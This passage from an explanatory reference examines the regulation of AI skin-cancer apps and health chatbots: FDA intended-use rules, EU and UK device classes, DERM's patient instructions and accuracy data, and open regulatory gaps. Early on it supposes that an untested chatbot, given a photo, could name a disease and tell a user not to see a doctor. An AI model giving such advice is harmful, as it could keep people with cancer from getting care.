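General chatbots have largely avoided the device rules by saying they have no medical purpose. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the feature was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The decision-support exemption doesn't cover such a product, because it advises patients. Whether the device rules apply depends on whether the FDA accepts that the product has no medical purpose.

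As a result, SkinVision needs a clinical trial before it can tell Americans that a mole is low risk, while a chatbot that has had no such trial may, given the same photo, name a disease and advise the user not to see a doctor. Regulating by intended use works better for a product that does one job, described by its maker, than for one that does whatever its user asks.

Regulators could close this gap by treating every health answer as medical advice. But that rule would also apply when chatbots explain test results or help people prepare for appointments, and it might lead companies to refuse even simple questions. A narrower rule could cover only replies that assess a user's own photo or tell them whether they need care, though companies would still have to detect those requests reliably.

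The FDA hasn't settled on an approach to generative AI devices. In a discussion paper published on 18 August, the FDA (2026) asks how it should assess their risks, evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. The FDA regulates products, while the states license doctors, and a chatbot that examines and advises patients has features of both a product and a doctor.

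The FDA has already cleared one product that uses a language model with patients. UpDoc, a clinical AI company, announced the clearance on 25 June 2026 and described its software as the first of its kind, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Clinicians use the software to set up AI agents that connect to patients' records and carry out certain care tasks. The clearance shows that the FDA will accept a patient-facing language model, but it is a weak precedent for a chatbot that anyone can consult about a mole, because clinicians decide how to deploy UpDoc's agents.

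### Device classes in Europe and Britain

Consumers in Europe can already use certified skin-cancer apps. The EU's device regulation normally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if that decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

By that logic, one might expect every melanoma checker to be in class III. In practice, three skin-cancer products have ended up in three different classes:

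| Product | EU class | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SkinVision | IIa | Gives lay people a risk rating |
| DermaSensor | IIb | Helps doctors assess a suspicious lesion |
| DERM | III | Can decide without a clinician that no action is needed |

DermaSensor (2026) announced its certificate in June. The differences probably reflect how each company describes its product's role. A later version of SkinVision's *Instructions for Use* tells users that the app gives no diagnosis and does not replace seeing a health professional. It also claims a sensitivity above 90% for the three most common skin cancers.

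Officially, a SkinVision rating is one piece of information among several, while DERM can close a case. This distinction is less clear at home. In the small Dutch pilot, about half of the patients with a harmless spot and a low rating said they would cancel their appointment, so SkinVision, the product in the lower regulatory class, would have closed their cases too.

A private certifier known as a notified body must review the evidence for products in all three of these classes. It examines class III products most closely, and their makers must also publish a summary of safety and clinical performance. But even class III products don't have to meet a minimum sensitivity for skin cancer. A certificate means that the reviewers accepted the company's evidence for the product's stated use, not that the product passed a common test or did better than one in a lower class.

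The EU's AI Act will add requirements for many medical devices that use AI, including rules on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The law as passed in 2024 set these to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028. Until they apply, most of the requirements for these devices come from the device regulation.

Britain's rules derive from an older EU law and can put the same software in a lower risk class than current EU rules do. Skin Analytics' *DERM*, an entry in a British government catalogue for public-sector buyers, lists the product as class III in the EU but class IIa in Britain. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, recommended DERM in May 2025 for early use in the NHS while researchers gather more evidence. That recommendation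 is separate from certification.

### What DERM may tell a patient

DERM received its class III certificate in early 2025, when it was a hospital system. DERM Zero followed in June 2026 and uses the same AI on ordinary phone photos. Skin Analytics (2026) says that Scarlet, a notified body, issued the certificate, and lists 33 compatible phones. Patients get DERM Zero through a healthcare provider, and anyone it flags is referred to that provider's specialists.

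Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use (For Patients)* (2026) names patients as direct users of DERM, who can use it to decide whether to see a doctor. A few months earlier, the company's instructions for clinicians had said that patients could take the photos but were not the intended users of the results. The patient version gives four examples of what DERM can return:

| Result | What the patient should do |
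| --- | --- |
| No further action | No appointment, but seek advice if the spot changes, hurts or bleeds, or is still a concern |
| Further action, not urgent | Make a routine appointment |
| Urgent action | See a professional as soon as possible, ideally within one to two weeks |
| Not assessed | Repeat the check, or see a professional "if you are concerned" |

The first three are clear. Each includes an action, and the urgent one has a deadline. The all-clear comes with advice on what to watch for and when to seek help, and the instructions warn that DERM may miss a cancer. The company's press release was less careful, saying that DERM Zero "definitively" marks lesions of no concern and offers dermatologist-level reassurance.

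The fourth result is the weakest. Elsewhere, the instructions tell people who repeatedly fail to get a result to seek medical advice, but the sample message tells them to do so only if they are concerned. That leaves the decision to people who used the software because they didn't know whether to be concerned.

Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use* (2026), written for clinicians, reports that DERM, which is used in hospitals, couldn't assess about 1.8% of 117,824 lesions in 2025. Either staff couldn't take a dermoscopic image, the images failed the quality check or there was a technical fault. All of these patients were automatically referred to a clinician. People at home will probably have more failed photos, and they may have to arrange the next step themselves.

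DERM also uses only the images. Under its instructions, patients shouldn't use it on a spot that is bleeding or has an open sore, or on the lips, palms or soles. They should speak to a health professional instead, but the instructions give no timeframe. The woman whose mole has doubled in size and bled twice could use DERM without breaking these rules if the mole isn't bleeding when she takes the photo. Unless the provider's app asks her about those changes, they won't affect the result.

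According to its instructions for clinicians, the software also doesn't screen for Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare and aggressive skin cancer. Skin Analytics advises caution for people with the two darkest skin types, because it has tested DERM mainly on lighter skin. A patient with dark skin can therefore get the same "no further action" result as anyone else, with less evidence to support it.

### How accurate is it without a dermoscope?

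Skin Analytics has published results for DERM's fifth version with each kind of image, using its default settings:

| Images used | Melanomas caught | All skin cancers caught | Benign lesions cleared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dermoscopic | 96.0% | 97.8% | 77.5% |
| Ordinary photos | 97.1% | 98.0% | 51.1% |
| Both | 96.5% | 98.1% | 78.1% |

Without a dermoscope, DERM still catches nearly every cancer but flags almost half of the benign lesions. The company appears to have set the cut-offs to keep sensitivity high, accepting more false alarms. It instructs healthcare organisations to rely on ordinary photos alone only when patients can't get dermoscopic images or a lesion is too large for the lens, but DERM Zero users normally have only ordinary photos.

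In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the photo-only figures would mean 98 cancers referred, two missed and 4,841 healthy people sent to a doctor. About one in 50 people referred would have cancer, almost exactly the 2% referral threshold. The invented app used throughout this reference would miss eight more cancers but send 2,861 fewer healthy people to a doctor. DERM's stricter approach is therefore better only if a missed cancer is more than about 358 times as bad as an unneeded visit. DERM would still avoid more than 5,000 unneeded visits compared with referring everyone.

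These calculations assume that DERM would perform equally well on the public's own photos, which nobody has shown. Skin Analytics describes the evidence only as a large set of consecutive real-world cases and cites "data held on file", so outsiders can't check how the company chose the cases or who took the photos. Harmless spots in the general population may also be easier to recognise than those that reach a skin-cancer clinic, which would mean fewer false alarms.

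The largest public set of results comes from *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, in which McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues examined DERM's clinical use in 31 primary-care and hospital services between December 2023 and November 2025. All six authors worked with the manufacturer. Of the 116,419 lesions that DERM assessed, 90,236 had a confirmed outcome, including 1,889 melanomas. DERM cleared 87% of the lesions that dermatologists judged benign without a biopsy, but only 24% of those that looked suspicious enough to biopsy and proved benign.

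Of the lesions DERM called benign, 99.5% were not skin cancer, so about one in 200 was. A dermatologist also reviewed every lesion and probably caught many of those cancers. A patient who gets "no further action" from DERM Zero does not get this second review. The chance of a missed cancer should be lower for most members of the public because fewer of them have cancer, but that depends on DERM working as well on their photos.

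Results from earlier versions of DERM are a reason for caution because they varied with the equipment. In a study of patients having biopsies, DERM detected 97.5% of cancers with one dermoscopic lens and 93.4% with another. In a combined analysis of three studies, its sensitivity for melanoma was 87.2% with a basic lens. The fifth version may well be better, but regulators have good reason to tie a device's approval to particular phones and lenses.

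Organisations that buy DERM can also choose between three settings that balance missed cancers against false alarms. The default is meant to catch 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas, and 90% of basal cell carcinomas. Two certified copies of the software could therefore give different advice about the same mole, and a patient would have no obvious way to know which setting was used.

The wording of some results also depends on who is being tested. The clinicians' version of DERM reports a condition as "probable" if more than 30% of the lesions it labels with that condition turn out to have it, and as "possible" if fewer do. A label that is right 35% of the time at a cancer clinic could be right much less often among the public, where "probable" would overstate the risk.

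### What the rules leave open

Neither the FDA's order nor the EU's device regulation limits how many cases a tool may decline to assess. The FDA lists a missing result among the risks of these devices and requires tests and instructions to reduce that risk. Its order doesn't specify whether rejected photos count towards the 90% sensitivity requirement.

If they don't, an app could meet the requirement while giving no advice to the people whose photos it rejects. In the SkinVision study at a Dutch skin cancer day, 45% of the spots got no rating.

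The rules also leave open what should happen after a tool rejects a photo. They don't specify how many times it may ask for another, or whether it must give advice based on the person's symptoms when it can't read the picture. They set no limit on the share of healthy people a tool may refer, no standard for calibration, and no deadlines for different levels of risk.

Regulators have good reasons not to write all of these numbers into law. The FDA argues that no single study design suits every device. A cap on referrals would be dangerous if it ignored prevalence, because a tool that rightly refers 5% of the general public might need to refer half the patients at a skin-cancer clinic. A strict limit on rejected photos could push developers to build tools that accept blurred photos and guess.

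Regulators could avoid most of these problems by requiring every developer to publish the share of photos it rejects, the share of users it refers and the advice it gives to people who get no result, broken down by skin type and age. Skin Analytics already publishes some of this for hospitals, where a clinician sees the patients that its software can't assess. The same figures would be more useful for people at home, who may not seek care after a photo is rejected.
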